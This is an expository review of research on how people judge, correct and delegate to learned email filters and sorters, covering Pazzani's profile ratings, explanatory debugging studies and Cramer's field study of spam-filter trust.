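The suggestion stage is the best part of the design for calibration because it lets people see what the agent would do before it acts. A user gets the full benefit by starting with the do-it threshold too high for any prediction to reach, so that even the agent's most confident predictions appear as suggestions. Once the user lowers the threshold, the agent acts on those predictions automatically, and the suggestion column shows only the less certain ones. The user may then conclude from the visible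 mistakes that the whole agent is poor, or may stop thinking about the automatic actions because they no longer appear there.

Maes and her colleagues published no test of how people chose their thresholds. Later research on spam filters examined whether people who train a filter delegate more to it.

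## Which learned mail filters people would accept: Pazzani's experiment

Maxims could explain a single suggestion but gave the user no short summary of how it would treat mail in general. Other learning methods produce such a summary, called a profile, which a filter applies to each message. In *Representation of Electronic Mail Filtering Profiles* (2000), Michael Pazzani of the University of California, Irvine, tested which kinds of profile people would be willing to use. He had 133 students rate nine profiles that software had learned from the same mail. The students gave low ratings to the profiles written as rules, although other researchers had recommended rules because people can read them.

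### The case for learned rules

Four years earlier, William Cohen of AT&T Laboratories had argued in *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail* (1996) for software that would learn keyword rules like the ones Information Lens users wrote by hand. One of his example rules recognised calls for papers, which invite researchers to submit work to a conference, by matching any message with "cfp" and "95" in the subject line. A year later the user would only have to change "95" to "96", whereas a program that learned purely from examples would first have to see some of the new announcements.

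Cohen believed that people would find such rules relatively easy to understand and modify. He also suspected that learning alone would not be enough, because people's interests and the mail they receive can change quickly, so he favoured a filter that combined learned rules with rules the user had written.

His program, Ripper, adds rules until they cover all the examples of a category. It builds each rule by adding conditions until the rule no longer matches any message outside the category. Afterwards it shortens the rules so they don't depend on quirks of the training mail.

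Cohen compared Ripper with a standard method that weighs every word in a message by how often it occurs there and how rare it is elsewhere. Ripper had the lower error rate on eight of 11 mailboxes from three users of a mail program called Ishmail. On folders from Cohen's own mail, the two methods were about equally accurate. Using readable rules therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, on this kind of mail.

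The Ishmail users were computer scientists who had all written some rules themselves. They filed the messages in these 11 mailboxes by hand, usually because they found it difficult to write accurate rules. Learned rules might therefore have helped even people who were good at writing their own. But Cohen measured only accuracy and computing time. He did not test whether users could understand or edit the rules, or whether they would let the rules handle their mail.

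### Three ways to describe the same mail

Pazzani collected 193 messages sent to one faculty member, 100 unwanted and 93 important. Sorting them was harder than removing junk, because the unwanted mail included talk announcements, grant opportunities and calls for papers that resembled important messages. Three learning programs each produced profiles for deciding whether to discard a message or forward it to the faculty member.

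Ripper produced a list of eight rules. One rule discarded any message whose body contained both "free" and "call", and another discarded any message with both "http" and "com". The filter forwarded every message that matched none of the rules.

The second program was a perceptron, a simple learning method that gives each word a numerical weight. Positive weights, such as those for "remove" (11) and "internet" (10), counted towards discarding a message, while negative weights, such as those for "me" (−10) and "ICS" (−14), the initials of the university's Department of Information and Computer Science, counted towards forwarding it. The filter added up the weights of the words in a message and discarded it if the total was above 1.

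Pazzani designed the third form, which he called a prototype. It consisted of a list of seven words typical of unwanted mail and a list of eight words typical of important mail. The filter discarded a message only if it contained more words from the first list than from the second.

At first he filled the lists with the words that best separated the two kinds of mail, but the resulting profiles were inaccurate. He then used a genetic algorithm, which searches for a good solution by repeatedly combining and altering earlier ones. It started with 100 pairs of lists, each drawn from one unwanted and one important message, and scored every pair by how accurately it sorted the training mail. High-scoring pairs were more likely to be used to make new ones, and only the best 100 were kept after each round. Pazzani reported that the prototypes were about as accurate as other common methods, though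 he gave no figures.

Suppose a colleague writes, "Call me before the ICS meeting; free after 3." The single-word profiles that Pazzani printed treat this message as follows.

| Profile | What the filter finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "free" and "call" both appear | Discard |
| Weighted sum | 7 (call) + 1 (free) − 10 (me) − 14 (ICS) − 6 (meeting) − 1 = −23 | Forward |
| Prototype | No words from the discard list, two from the forward list ("me" and "ICS") | Forward |

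The rule discards the message because a single match is enough. It doesn't use the words "me" and "ICS", which strongly suggest that the message comes from someone in the department. The other two profiles use evidence both for and against discarding the message.

Prototypes also make mistakes. If a co-author writes, "Send us the papers by Friday," the prototype discards the message because "us" and "papers" are on its discard list and none of the words are on its forward list. The other two profiles forward it because none of the rules match and the weighted sum is 1 − 1 = 0.

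All three would discard the airline's notice if it said only that the flight had moved and gave a web address ending in ".com". That address matches the rule about "http" and "com". In the weighted sum, "http" adds 8, "com" subtracts 3, and the final subtraction of 1 leaves 4. The prototype has "http" on its discard list, and nothing in the message counts toward keeping it. The form of a profile affects which mistakes a filter makes, but considering evidence both for and against discarding a message doesn't help when the message contains only one kind.

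### How the students rated the profiles

The students were all majoring in information and computer science and took part for extra credit. Pazzani asked them to imagine being the faculty member's assistant. Each student saw 40 randomly chosen messages and decided whether to forward or discard each one. The software then showed whether the decision was correct.

This practice taught most of them what the faculty member wanted. On the first ten messages, 15 of the 133 students made no more than one error, and on the last ten, 81 did. The other 52 still got at least two wrong, so many students judged the profiles with imperfect knowledge of the task.

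They then saw nine profiles, one at a time and in random order. They rated, from −3 to +3, how willing they would be to use each one for the decisions they had just made themselves.

Each learning program supplied three of the nine profiles. The first of each three used single words. The second could also use pairs of words, such as "computer science", which Pazzani expected people to find more meaningful. The third used word pairs too, but Pazzani deliberately trained it on noisy data, reversing the labels on a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the messages. According to Pazzani, these noisy profiles made mistakes on 20 per cent of the original mail.

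| Form of profile | Single words | Word pairs | Word pairs, 20% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.015 | −0.135 | −0.105 |
| Weighted sum | 0.421 | 0.518 | −0.120 |
| Prototype | 0.677 | 1.06 | 0.195 |

Pazzani used a stricter test of significance than usual because each of the eight comparisons added another chance of a false positive. Prototypes with word pairs scored significantly higher than both rules with word pairs (by about 1.2 points, t = 5.64) and weighted sums with word pairs (by about 0.54 points, t = 2.84). The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, so a larger value makes chance a less likely explanation.

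Word pairs raised the average rating of prototypes from 0.677 to 1.06, but the increase narrowly missed significance (t = 2.37). They made no reliable difference to the ratings of the other two forms. Pazzani did not report a test of weighted sums against rules, although their average ratings differed by 0.65 points when both used word pairs.

Even the highest-rated profile averaged only about a third of the way from neutral to the top of the scale. Students also disagreed a good deal. With 133 students, a t value of 5.64 implies that the difference between a student's ratings of the prototype and the rules had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If those differences roughly followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the students preferred the rules.

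### Whether they could recognise a worse profile

Comparing the noisy profiles with the accurate ones shows that the students' willingness followed the quality of the filter, at least in part, for prototypes and weighted sums. On average, students rated the noisy prototype about 0.87 points lower than the accurate one (t = 4.88), and the noisy weighted sum about 0.64 points lower than its accurate counterpart (t = 2.99). They rated the noisy rules 0.03 points higher than the accurate rules, a negligible difference.

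The students never saw a profile sort any mail, so they must have relied on the words it contained and on what they had learned from practice. Pazzani thought the reversed labels might have changed which words appeared in the weighted sum. He doubted that people could detect small changes in the weights, even if those changes made the filter less accurate. Each comparison used only one pair of profiles, and reversing a different 20 per cent of the labels might have produced a larger or smaller drop.

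The ratings were a poorer guide to quality across the three forms. If the accurate profiles were about equally reliable, as Pazzani's remarks suggest, well-calibrated students should have rated them about equally. But on average they rated even the noisy prototype, for which he had spoiled a fifth of the training labels, higher than the accurate rules, though he did not test that difference. He published no error rates for the accurate profiles, so it is unclear whether the students trusted the rules too little or the prototypes too much.

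An earlier experiment shows more directly how people's willingness to use a model can diverge from its accuracy. In *The Independent Sign Bias*, Pazzani and Bay (1999) asked 47 students who knew baseball to rate, again from −3 to +3, equations that estimated players' salaries. Ordinary regression, which finds the equation that best fits the data, had given some variables the wrong sign. In one equation, hitting more doubles lowered a player's estimated salary. The wrong signs arose because the variables overlapped. For example, a player with many doubles also has many hits, which the equation already counted.

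Equations from ordinary regression had an average rating of −0.816. Two methods that used only intuitive signs averaged 0.603 and 0.851. The first predicted salaries about as well as ordinary regression. The second had the highest rating of the five methods in the study but also the largest prediction error, with a squared error about a tenth greater than that of ordinary regression. The students could tell when a sign was wrong, but apparently not when a weight was the wrong size.

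Similarly, the mail profile gave "com" a weight of −3, which favoured forwarding, although the word was much more common in unwanted mail. This probably offset part of the weight of 8 on "http", which often appears in the same web address. A reader who doesn't know this may take the negative weight for a mistake and trust the filter less than they should.

Seeing the weights may also not help people catch individual errors, a question Pazzani did not test. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of a model with two variables were the best at guessing what it would predict. But participants who saw the weights were less likely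 to correct the model when it seriously overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

Too much information seems to have caused the disadvantage, which almost disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments. A mail user who studies a list of 30 weighted words could likewise overlook the strange feature of the message that matters.

### Why readable rules were not convincing

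Pazzani originally planned to study only rules. He changed his mind after he ran Ripper and other rule learners with many settings and found that their rules were easy to understand but not believable. He thought this was because people can easily imagine counterexamples. For example, a rule that discards mail containing "XXX" as pornography would also discard a message about "Superbowl XXX".

This explanation fits the colleague's message about the ICS meeting, since almost anyone can think of a welcome message that contains "free" and "call". Counterexamples to a prototype are harder to invent because the reader has to keep two lists in mind and compare the counts. So the students may have preferred prototypes partly because the prototypes' mistakes were less obvious. But Pazzani did not ask the students why they preferred them, and other explanations also fit his results.

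Some of the rules looked arbitrary. One discarded messages that contained "by" and "Humanities", and another discarded messages that contained "over", "you" and "can". These combinations may have separated the 193 messages well, but a reader has little reason to expect them to work as well on future mail.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls a model comprehensible if people can apply it to new cases without making many mistakes, and plausible if they find it convincing. The paper gives the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply it, but it doesn't fit what people know about the weather.

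The rules may also have seemed to be based on too little evidence. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements of learned rules from 390 people and found no general preference for shorter rules. In two of the four subject areas they tested, people preferred longer ones. Similarly, in the baseball study, equations that left out many variables had relatively low ratings even when their signs were intuitive. But length cannot fully explain the mail ratings. Students gave the single-word prototype a higher average rating than the corresponding weighted sum, even though the printed prototype contained 15 words and the sum contained 30.

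Pazzani also assumed that people understood the rules, but more recent work suggests that this depends on the circumstances. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how an AI model would classify wines or mushrooms. Weights helped more with wine, while rules helped more with mushrooms, where the relationship between the features and the answer was less linear. People also predicted the model's answers less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them. Someone who reads a filter's rules only while setting it up may therefore struggle to predict what it will do a month later.

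Designers can make learned rules more believable by making them agree with what people already know. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001, online 2018) tested this with rules for detecting dementia and for assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Some of the rules came from a learning program that had to follow medical knowledge about whether a finding makes a condition more or less likely. These rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them. A mail filter could follow a similar restriction, such as never counting the name of the user's department as a sign of junk. The low ratings in Pazzani's experiment therefore apply to the rules Ripper produced in 2000, and perhaps not to every rule software might learn.

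### Other people's mail and other people's rules

Pazzani measured only how willing students said they were to accept a profile. The mail belonged to a faculty member they were pretending to assist, so they would not have suffered if a profile had discarded an important message. People may be stricter about their own mail, or more forgiving if their inbox is overflowing. The students studied computing, so they were probably more comfortable with weighted sums than most people. Pazzani also warned that a better display, with colours to show the direction and size of each weight, might have changed how the forms of profile compared.

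He also didn't include any rules that people had written themselves. Information Lens users knew what each of their rules was for, but Pazzani's students had to guess why Ripper had combined "by" with "Humanities".

A more recent experiment let people build filters for their own preferences in three ways. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that they were YouTube creators who wanted to remove unwanted comments. Each participant labelled 100 comments as a test set, then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools. They trained a filter by labelling examples with the first, wrote keyword rules with the second, and used the third to describe unwanted comments in plain language to GPT-4, a large language model from 2023.

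GPT-4 had the highest recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter removes. Its recall was 23 percentage points higher than that of the rules and about 21 points higher than that of the filter trained on labels. GPT-4 and the rules had similar precision, the share of removed comments that were actually unwanted. Yet Wang and colleagues found no significant differences in how participants ranked the three tools for use in real life.

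Rules therefore did better in this comparison than in Pazzani's. Participants liked them for specific subjects, such as a distressing news event they wanted to avoid. A plausible reason is that participants wrote the rules themselves, since people who choose the keywords know what those keywords are meant to catch, but the studies differ in too many ways to show that this was the cause.

Some participants nevertheless had more confidence in a learned filter than in their own ability to write rules. One said, "I would actually trust the algorithm finding trends more," and mentioned a lack of experience and time. Another, who had no rule to read, worried that the filter might learn the wrong pattern from the labels. If many of the unwanted comments happened to mention Texas, it might start removing comments about Texas.

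### Changing a profile after a mistake

Cohen recommended rules partly because people could edit them, and Pazzani acknowledged that prototypes were weak in this respect. If the faculty member discovers the discarded message about the ICS meeting, they can fix the problem by adding "and does not contain ICS" to the rule about "free" and "call". They can see from reading the rule that the change can affect only messages that contain all three words.

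Suppose that too many sales calls are getting past the prototype, so the user adds "call" to the discard list. The filter will now discard every message that contains "call" and previously had equal numbers of words from the two lists, such as "Call home", which had no words from either. This is hard to foresee from looking at the prototype, so the form of profile that people in Pazzani's experiment were most willing to adopt would have been hard for them to repair. Pazzani planned an editing tool that would show how each change affected the training messages.

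People can't always repair a rule they can read. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants understood the rules' mistakes better than those of the other two filters. They could fix some mistakes, for instance by adding a missing spelling, but struggled when the same word was offensive in one comment and harmless in another. They also tended to add new categories of unwanted comments rather than narrow their existing rules, which took more thought. Over the 15 minutes, their rules caught more unwanted comments but became no more precise.

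## Explaining a learned email sorter and letting users correct it

Pazzani's students judged a filter by reading its whole profile. In daily use, people more often wonder about a single decision, such as why a message went to the wrong folder. From 2007, researchers at Oregon State University and elsewhere tested email sorters that explained each decision and let people correct the reasoning behind it.

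An explanation can help users predict what the sorter will do or explain why it did something. It can also change how much they trust the sorter. Neither effect guarantees better calibration. Suppose a sorter files an airline's flight notice under Promotions and gives the word "fare" as its reason. The user understands the mistake but still doesn't know whether the sorter makes similar mistakes every day or once a year.

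### Rules, keywords and similar messages

For *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues asked 13 students with no background in computer science to help improve an email assistant. The study used 122 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron, who had filed them in four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. The students read 40 of the filed messages to learn what belonged in each folder, then worked through printouts of the rest in three 15-minute blocks. They decided whether the assistant had predicted the right folder and suggested how it should change its reasoning.

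Each block used a different kind of explanation:

- **Rules.** Ripper, the program that had produced Pazzani's rules, sorted the messages. The printout showed the rule that had matched, followed by the other rules.
- **Keywords.** A naive Bayes classifier, which gives every word a weight for each folder, sorted the messages. The printout listed up to five words that counted for the chosen folder and up to five that counted against it.
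- **Similar messages.** The same classifier sorted the messages, but the printout showed the earlier message that had most influenced the decision and highlighted important words the two had in common.

Nine of the 13 students said they understood rules best, three chose keywords and one chose similar messages. In a short test, nearly all of them could predict where the sorter would put a new message when it used rules or keywords, but only four could do so with similar messages. Only three came close to explaining a decision based on a similar message.

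The poor result may not apply to Maxims, which also justified its suggestions with similar messages, because Maxims decided by comparing messages. Naive Bayes adds up the weights of all the words, so a single similar message gave only a rough idea of how it classified a message. One student complained that "points" was the only keyword, but the classifier had used many other words that the printout did not highlight.

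A smaller problem was the keyword explanations' list of words that counted against a folder. It described them as words whose absence would have made the sorter more certain, and no student said anything good about the list.

Seven of the 13 students liked rules best overall, three preferred keywords and three preferred similar messages. This is weak evidence of a general preference, because even if all three were equally popular, seven or more students would choose rules about one time in ten.

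The students sometimes liked explanations for qualities that had little to do with how good the reasons were. The similar-message explanations began with "Wow!", and several students enjoyed the chatty tone. Another student liked these explanations best because they "seemed the most accurate", but the classifier behind them agreed with the mailbox's owner on only 60 per cent of all the mail, compared with 75 per cent for Ripper.

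The accuracy that students experienced did not predict any of their ratings, but with 13 people, Stumpf and colleagues could have detected only a strong relationship. Comparing accuracy with ratings was as close as the study came to examining calibration. The study measured understanding and preference, and the researchers classified only one of 499 remarks as an expression of trust.

### Why rules did better than in Pazzani's experiment

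Pazzani's students gave rules low ratings, and the difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement. A rule that explains one decision only has to make sense for one message. "Put the email in Resume if it's from Toni Graham" is a good explanation when she has asked about a job posting, but as part of a filter, the same rule would also put her lunch invitations in Resume. Pazzani asked students whether they would let a set of rules handle all the mail, so they had reason to consider such mistakes.

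The experiments differed in other ways. Pazzani's filters discarded messages, whereas the sorters that Stumpf and colleagues used only chose a folder. Ripper was the more accurate of their two programs, and none of their explanations resembled the prototypes that Pazzani's students rated highest. Neither experiment varied only the task. Even so, a person can consistently accept a rule as the reason for a past decision and refuse to let it sort future mail.

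### What happened to the students' suggestions

The students made 331 comments and suggestions about the sorters' reasoning. Just over half proposed adding or removing words, and another 12 per cent concerned the weights. Other ideas were harder for a program to use, such as treating typing errors as a sign of personal mail or filing a reply with the message it answered. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing learning methods could use about half the suggestions.

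The students also corrected the folders. They disagreed with the sorter on 28 per cent of messages, correctly on 22 per cent and wrongly on 6 per cent. After their corrections, accuracy was 71 to 72 per cent for all three kinds of explanation, well above the 60 per cent that naive Bayes had achieved alone but slightly below Ripper's 75 per cent. The figures cover different sets of messages, so they don't prove that the students made Ripper's results worse, but they don't suggest an improvement either.

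In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues tested how the suggestions about words and weights would have affected the classifier. They applied those from the keyword and similar-message blocks to naive Bayes and tested it on 371 other messages from two of the folders. For comparison, they trained another version only on the students' folder corrections.

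They first treated the suggestions as constraints. If a student said a word was important for a folder, for example, the classifier had to count it in that folder's favour. This reduced accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points for suggestions from the keyword block and about 3 for those from the similar-message block. Some suggestions added nothing new, such as the word "enron" for Enron News, and others forced the classifier into worse settings.

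The researchers then tried a method they called user co-training. The program counted how many of the student's chosen words appeared in each unsorted message, combined the count with its own confidence, and added the ten clearest cases to its training mail. Average accuracy rose from 64 to 77 per cent with suggestions from the keyword block, but did not reliably improve with those from the similar-message block.

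Even 77 per cent is only slightly better than putting every message under Personal, which would have scored 76 per cent because the owner had filed 283 of the 371 test messages there.

One student's results show how hard it is to predict the effect of a correction. With folder corrections alone, the classifier was 65 per cent accurate. Adding the student's keyword suggestions raised accuracy to 73 per cent under co-training but lowered it to about 30 per cent when the program treated them as constraints. Even if the student had understood the explanations perfectly, they could not have predicted from them whether the suggestions would help or hurt.

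In an experiment, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues let 43 students see the effects of their corrections immediately. The program in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008) showed the ten main keywords behind each decision. Students could add keywords, remove them or increase the weight of each one. The program then sorted the inbox again and highlighted in red every message whose predicted folder had changed.

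For 60 per cent of the 30 students whose logs survived, a sorter trained on their edits and folder choices was more accurate than one trained on the original owners' folder choices alone. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 46 per cent drop to a 54 per cent improvement. The sorter had started with only 50 training messages, so a small edit could re-sort most of the inbox. Twelve of the 43 students complained about this, which the researchers called the "wall of red", while 16 complained that the sorter learned too little from them. One described the experience as "1 step forward, 2 steps back at times."

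The researchers in this study did ask students about trust, and the average rating was neutral. But they did not report whether students with accurate sorters trusted them more than students with poor ones did. The neutral average could include students who trusted a sorter that their own edits had ruined.

### A sorter with visible probabilities

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built EluciDebug, a sorter with an editing tool much like the one Pazzani had planned, and tested it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). They wanted to help people who didn't have enough mail on a subject to train a sorter by example.

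EluciDebug used a version of naive Bayes that counts how often each word appears. For each folder, it calculated

score = share of training messages in the folder × product of the probabilities of the message's words in that folder.

If a word appeared twice in the message, its probability entered the product twice. The program chose the folder with the highest score and divided each score by the total to obtain a percentage. It estimated the probability of a word in a folder as

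(p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words),

where F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training mail. The number p is usually 1, which stops a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the folder's whole score to zero.

In this invented example, the owner has filed two messages under Travel and eight under Promotions, and the program considers only three words.

| Word | Times in Travel | Times in Promotions |
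|---|---|---|
| flight | 3 | 5 |
| fare | 1 | 8 |
| rebooking | 0 | 0 |

A new message contains "flight" and "rebooking" once each. Travel scores 2/10 × 4/7 × 1/7, or 0.0163, and Promotions scores 8/10 × 6/16 × 1/16, or 0.0188. The program therefore puts the message in Promotions with 53 per cent confidence. Travel would score higher on the words alone, but Promotions scores higher overall because it is four times as large.

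EluciDebug showed both parts of this calculation. In a cloud of words from the message, each word's colour showed which folder it was evidence for, and its size showed how strong that evidence was. Below it, a bar chart compared the sizes of the folders. In another panel, users could see every word the program used, add or remove words, and drag a bar to make a word more important for a folder. They could also assign messages to folders by hand. After each change, arrows showed whether the program's confidence had risen or fallen, and a grey background marked messages whose predicted folder had changed. An undo button reversed changes to the words.

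Dragging a bar changed p. If the owner raises p for "rebooking" in Travel from 1 to 4, Travel's score becomes 2/10 × 4/10 × 4/10, or 0.032, and the program moves the message to Travel with 63 per cent confidence. The edit also lowers the probability of "flight" in Travel from 4/7 to 4/10, because the probabilities of all the words in a folder must add up to 1. For a message that contains only "flight", the probability of Travel drops from 28 to 21 per cent. The arrows are useful because few people would predict this.

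### What half an hour of editing achieved

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only assign messages to folders. Both versions started with five messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make the sorter's predictions as accurate as possible.

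People with the full version added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and changed the importance of words 18.3 times. They assigned 47 messages to folders, compared with 182 in the other group.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. The full version averaged 0.85 and the basic version 0.77. But the basic version considered only ten words at a time, whereas text classifiers often use nearly all the words in their training mail. When the researchers recalculated the results with every word from the messages participants had labelled, the basic version scored higher, with 0.94 against 0.87 for the full version.

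Each action by the editing group improved the sorter more, but the other group labelled almost four times as many messages. The editing tools seem to have drawn the editing group away from labelling, and three people in that group labelled no messages. Editing words is the better method for someone with only ten relevant messages, but someone with hundreds of messages that are quick to label may do better with a plain sorter that uses every word.

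Afterwards, participants explained how a sorter would classify 12 short messages. Those who had used the full version averaged 15.8 points out of 24, 52 per cent more than the 10.4 averaged by those who had used the basic version. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to a topic. On these, the full-version group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the basic group 2.8.

The comparison was somewhat unfair because the full-version group could see a chart of important words during the test and the basic group could not. Part of the difference therefore reflects how useful the chart was rather than what people had learned. The chart did little to help the full-version group understand the effect of folder size, on which they averaged only 1.8 points out of 8. Many of them would probably not have understood why the flight message above went to Promotions.

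People who understood the sorter better tended to produce more accurate sorters, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The full-version group rated their program more helpful (4.8 versus 4.3 on a six-point scale). One participant said, "I felt in control of all the settings." Kulesza and colleagues did not measure trust or its calibration. A participant could have known exactly which words the sorter used and still overestimated how often it was right.

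### Whether explanations changed trust

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues measured trust directly in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), again using messages about hockey and baseball. They ran two online experiments with 180 people each. The sorter was right about 75 per cent of the time in one experiment and about 95 per cent in the other. Participants imagined that they were sorting their boss's mail and reviewed 20 decisions. Half of them saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Some participants could correct the folder or suggest important words, while others could give no feedback.

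Explanations lowered people's trust in the weaker sorter and their willingness to use it. This may have improved calibration, since the sorter got five of the 20 messages wrong. But ratings on a seven-point scale cannot show whether the explanations corrected overtrust or made people too suspicious. Most people can also tell a hockey message from a baseball message without help, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where an explanation is the only clue to an error.

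Being able to give feedback raised participants' trust in the weaker sorter, although the sorter did not use the feedback. The researchers had told participants that the sorter would use it after the 20 messages, so they had some reason to expect better results. But their trust rose before they had seen any improvement, and experiments by Stumpf and colleagues show that corrections can make a sorter worse.

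Asking people to suggest words reduced their trust in the stronger sorter if they had seen no explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues concluded that designers should not ask for such detailed feedback without first explaining the sorter's decisions.

In both experiments, people generally expected the sorter to improve, even if they had given it no feedback. This expectation would have been right for Maxims, which learned from its users' actions. But if a sorter does not learn from use, expecting it to improve is a mistake that could lead someone to delegate more than its record justifies.

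## Trainable and rule-based spam filters at work

Cramer and colleagues visited 43 employees of two research organisations, watched them deal with their own mail, and asked about the spam filters already running on it. Unlike participants in the experiments with email sorters that explained themselves, these employees risked losing their own messages. Some of the filters learned from their users' corrections and others followed fixed rules. The people who trained their filters did not seem to give them riskier work than the people who didn't, although Maes had expected trust to grow as a user trained an agent.

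### Two filters and how to correct them

Twelve of the participants used the filter built into Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, mostly in versions from 2005 and 2006. Like the sorter in EluciDebug, this Bayesian filter learns which words are typical of each kind of message from examples the user has marked. It put a junk icon next to a suspicious message in the inbox and showed a warning when the user opened it. The user could correct a mistake by clicking the icon or a button.

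Another 19 people had a filter on a central mail server. It checked each message against a fixed set of rules and calculated a score from the ones that matched. If the score was high enough, the filter added it to the subject line, where users could easily see it. Users could not correct this filter, but they could add their own rules. The remaining 12 people had both filters. Either filter could label, move or delete spam, depending on the settings.

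Suppose the server filter marks any message that scores at least 5 points as spam, using invented numbers for illustration. Its rules give a message 2 points if the sender mails thousands of people at once, 1.5 if the subject line mentions a price, and 2 if a link leads somewhere unexpected. An airline's notice about a changed flight and a new fare could score 5.5 and be marked as spam. A Thunderbird user who found such a mistake could click once and hope the filter would do better next time, while a user of the server filter would have to write an exception for the airline or put up with the mistake.

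Unlike Information Lens users, people with the server filter had not written most of its rules, and Cramer and colleagues do not report whether any had read them. Their study therefore mainly compares a filter people could train with one they couldn't. Today's large providers use one filter system for everyone. Kumaran explains in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that Google uses machine learning driven by users' feedback, along with signals such as the sender's IP address and domain.

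### What people thought of their filters

Each visit lasted 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers had asked participants not to use email earlier that day, so the visit would show their usual routine of checking mail and dealing with spam. The researchers recorded the filter's settings, interviewed the participant, and finished with a questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 6. The participants were probably more comfortable with software than most office workers, since 28 of the 43 worked in fields related to computer science. On average they received 18 legitimate messages and 26 spam messages a day.

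Participants liked having a spam filter much more than they trusted it. On average, they rated the statement that using one is a good idea at 5.7 and the filter's usefulness at 5.3, but their trust in it at only 3.15, just above the middle of the scale. These ratings are compatible because a filter that marks most of the spam saves time even if its user still looks through what it has marked.

Cramer and colleagues found no significant differences between people who used the trainable filter, the server filter or both in how useful or easy to use they considered the filter, their general attitude towards it, or how much they trusted it. This doesn't show that people trusted the two kinds of filter equally, because the groups were small, with 12, 14 and 16 members. By a rough calculation from the spread of the trust ratings, a comparison of 12 people with 14 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting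 a difference of about 1.5 points, a quarter of the scale, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers also did not assign people to filters, so users of the two kinds may have differed in other ways.

The group sizes are also puzzling. The researchers count 19 people with only the server filter and 12 with both when they describe the filters, but 14 and 16 in the comparison. A few missing answers could explain why the total fell from 43 to 42, but not why the group with both filters grew.

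*User Interaction with User-Adaptive Information Filters* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2007) is an earlier account that reports 48 participants. They seem to be largely the same people as in the 2009 account, because both include 30 men and report the same average and reliability coefficient for the usefulness ratings. The 2007 findings therefore add detail to those of 2009 but do not independently confirm them.

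### Why so few let the filter delete

In the 2009 analysis, 15 people let their filter only label spam, 22 let it move spam to another folder and four let it delete spam. People who delegated more found the filter more useful (p = 0.001) and easier to use (p = 0.036), and had a more positive attitude towards it (p = 0.003). Cramer and colleagues suggest that such opinions make people more likely to hand over riskier tasks. Delegating more could also improve people's opinions of the filter, since one that clears spam out of the inbox does more for its user than one that only labels it.

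Trust was not reliably related to delegation. The small number of people who allowed deletion may have hidden a link, as may the way the researchers measured trust. The trust score was based on four statements, listed in the appendix to Cramer's doctoral thesis, *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (2010). One is about trusting the filter not to label important messages as spam, and another is about trusting it to label all incoming spam.

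Losing real messages and letting spam through are different errors, and only losing real messages should stop anyone from allowing deletion. Averaging the statements hides this difference. A person who sees spam in the inbox every morning but has never lost a real message could get the same middling trust score as someone who sees no spam but has lost real messages, even though only the first person has good reason to let the filter delete.

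In their 2007 chapter, Cramer and colleagues concluded that people appreciate filters but do not accept fully automated filtering. That is true of deletion, which most of the 41 people in the later analysis refused and which they couldn't undo. But 26 of the 41 let the filter either move or delete mail, so nearly two thirds allowed it to take messages out of the inbox before they had read them.

In the interviews, people said they chose their settings mostly based on what would happen if they lost a message, such as one from a new client. The only person who let the filter delete everything it classified as spam said he could easily take the risk, because anyone with something important to tell him would get in touch again. Mackay had heard the same reasoning from managers who used strict delete rules. The four people who allowed any deletion also seemed to receive the most spam, so they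 had more to gain from it than the others.

A single mistake could also matter a great deal. Participants judged their filters mainly by the errors they had noticed, and some described what the researchers call "critical errors", such as a friend's message in the spam folder or obvious spam that the filter had missed. One lost message from a friend is weak evidence of a filter's error rate, but it shows that the filter can make the kind of mistake its user fears most.

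Risk does not fully explain why people were reluctant to delegate decisions, because they were also reluctant when a bad choice could hardly hurt them. The 2007 chapter describes a second, smaller study in which 15 people used a program that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. They liked its recommendations and gave it an average trust rating of 5.2 on a seven-point scale, but ten of them would not let it choose artworks for them. Choosing pictures is enjoyable, which may be why they wanted to keep doing it themselves.

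Seven of the 15 used a version that showed which topics the program thought they liked. They trusted it no more than the others did, and were less convinced that it was learning from their ratings, although groups this small provide only weak evidence. None of them clicked the "why?" button that explained a recommendation.

Peng and Silver (2005), in *User Control over User Adaptation*, tested an email program that learned to recognise spam and used cut-offs to decide how to treat each message. One version fixed the cut-offs at the best values, and another let users adjust them. People preferred the adjustable version even when their adjustments made the filter less accurate. Maes and Kozierok had left such cut-offs to the user, and so had Horvitz in LookOut. This result is a reason to doubt that users will set them well.

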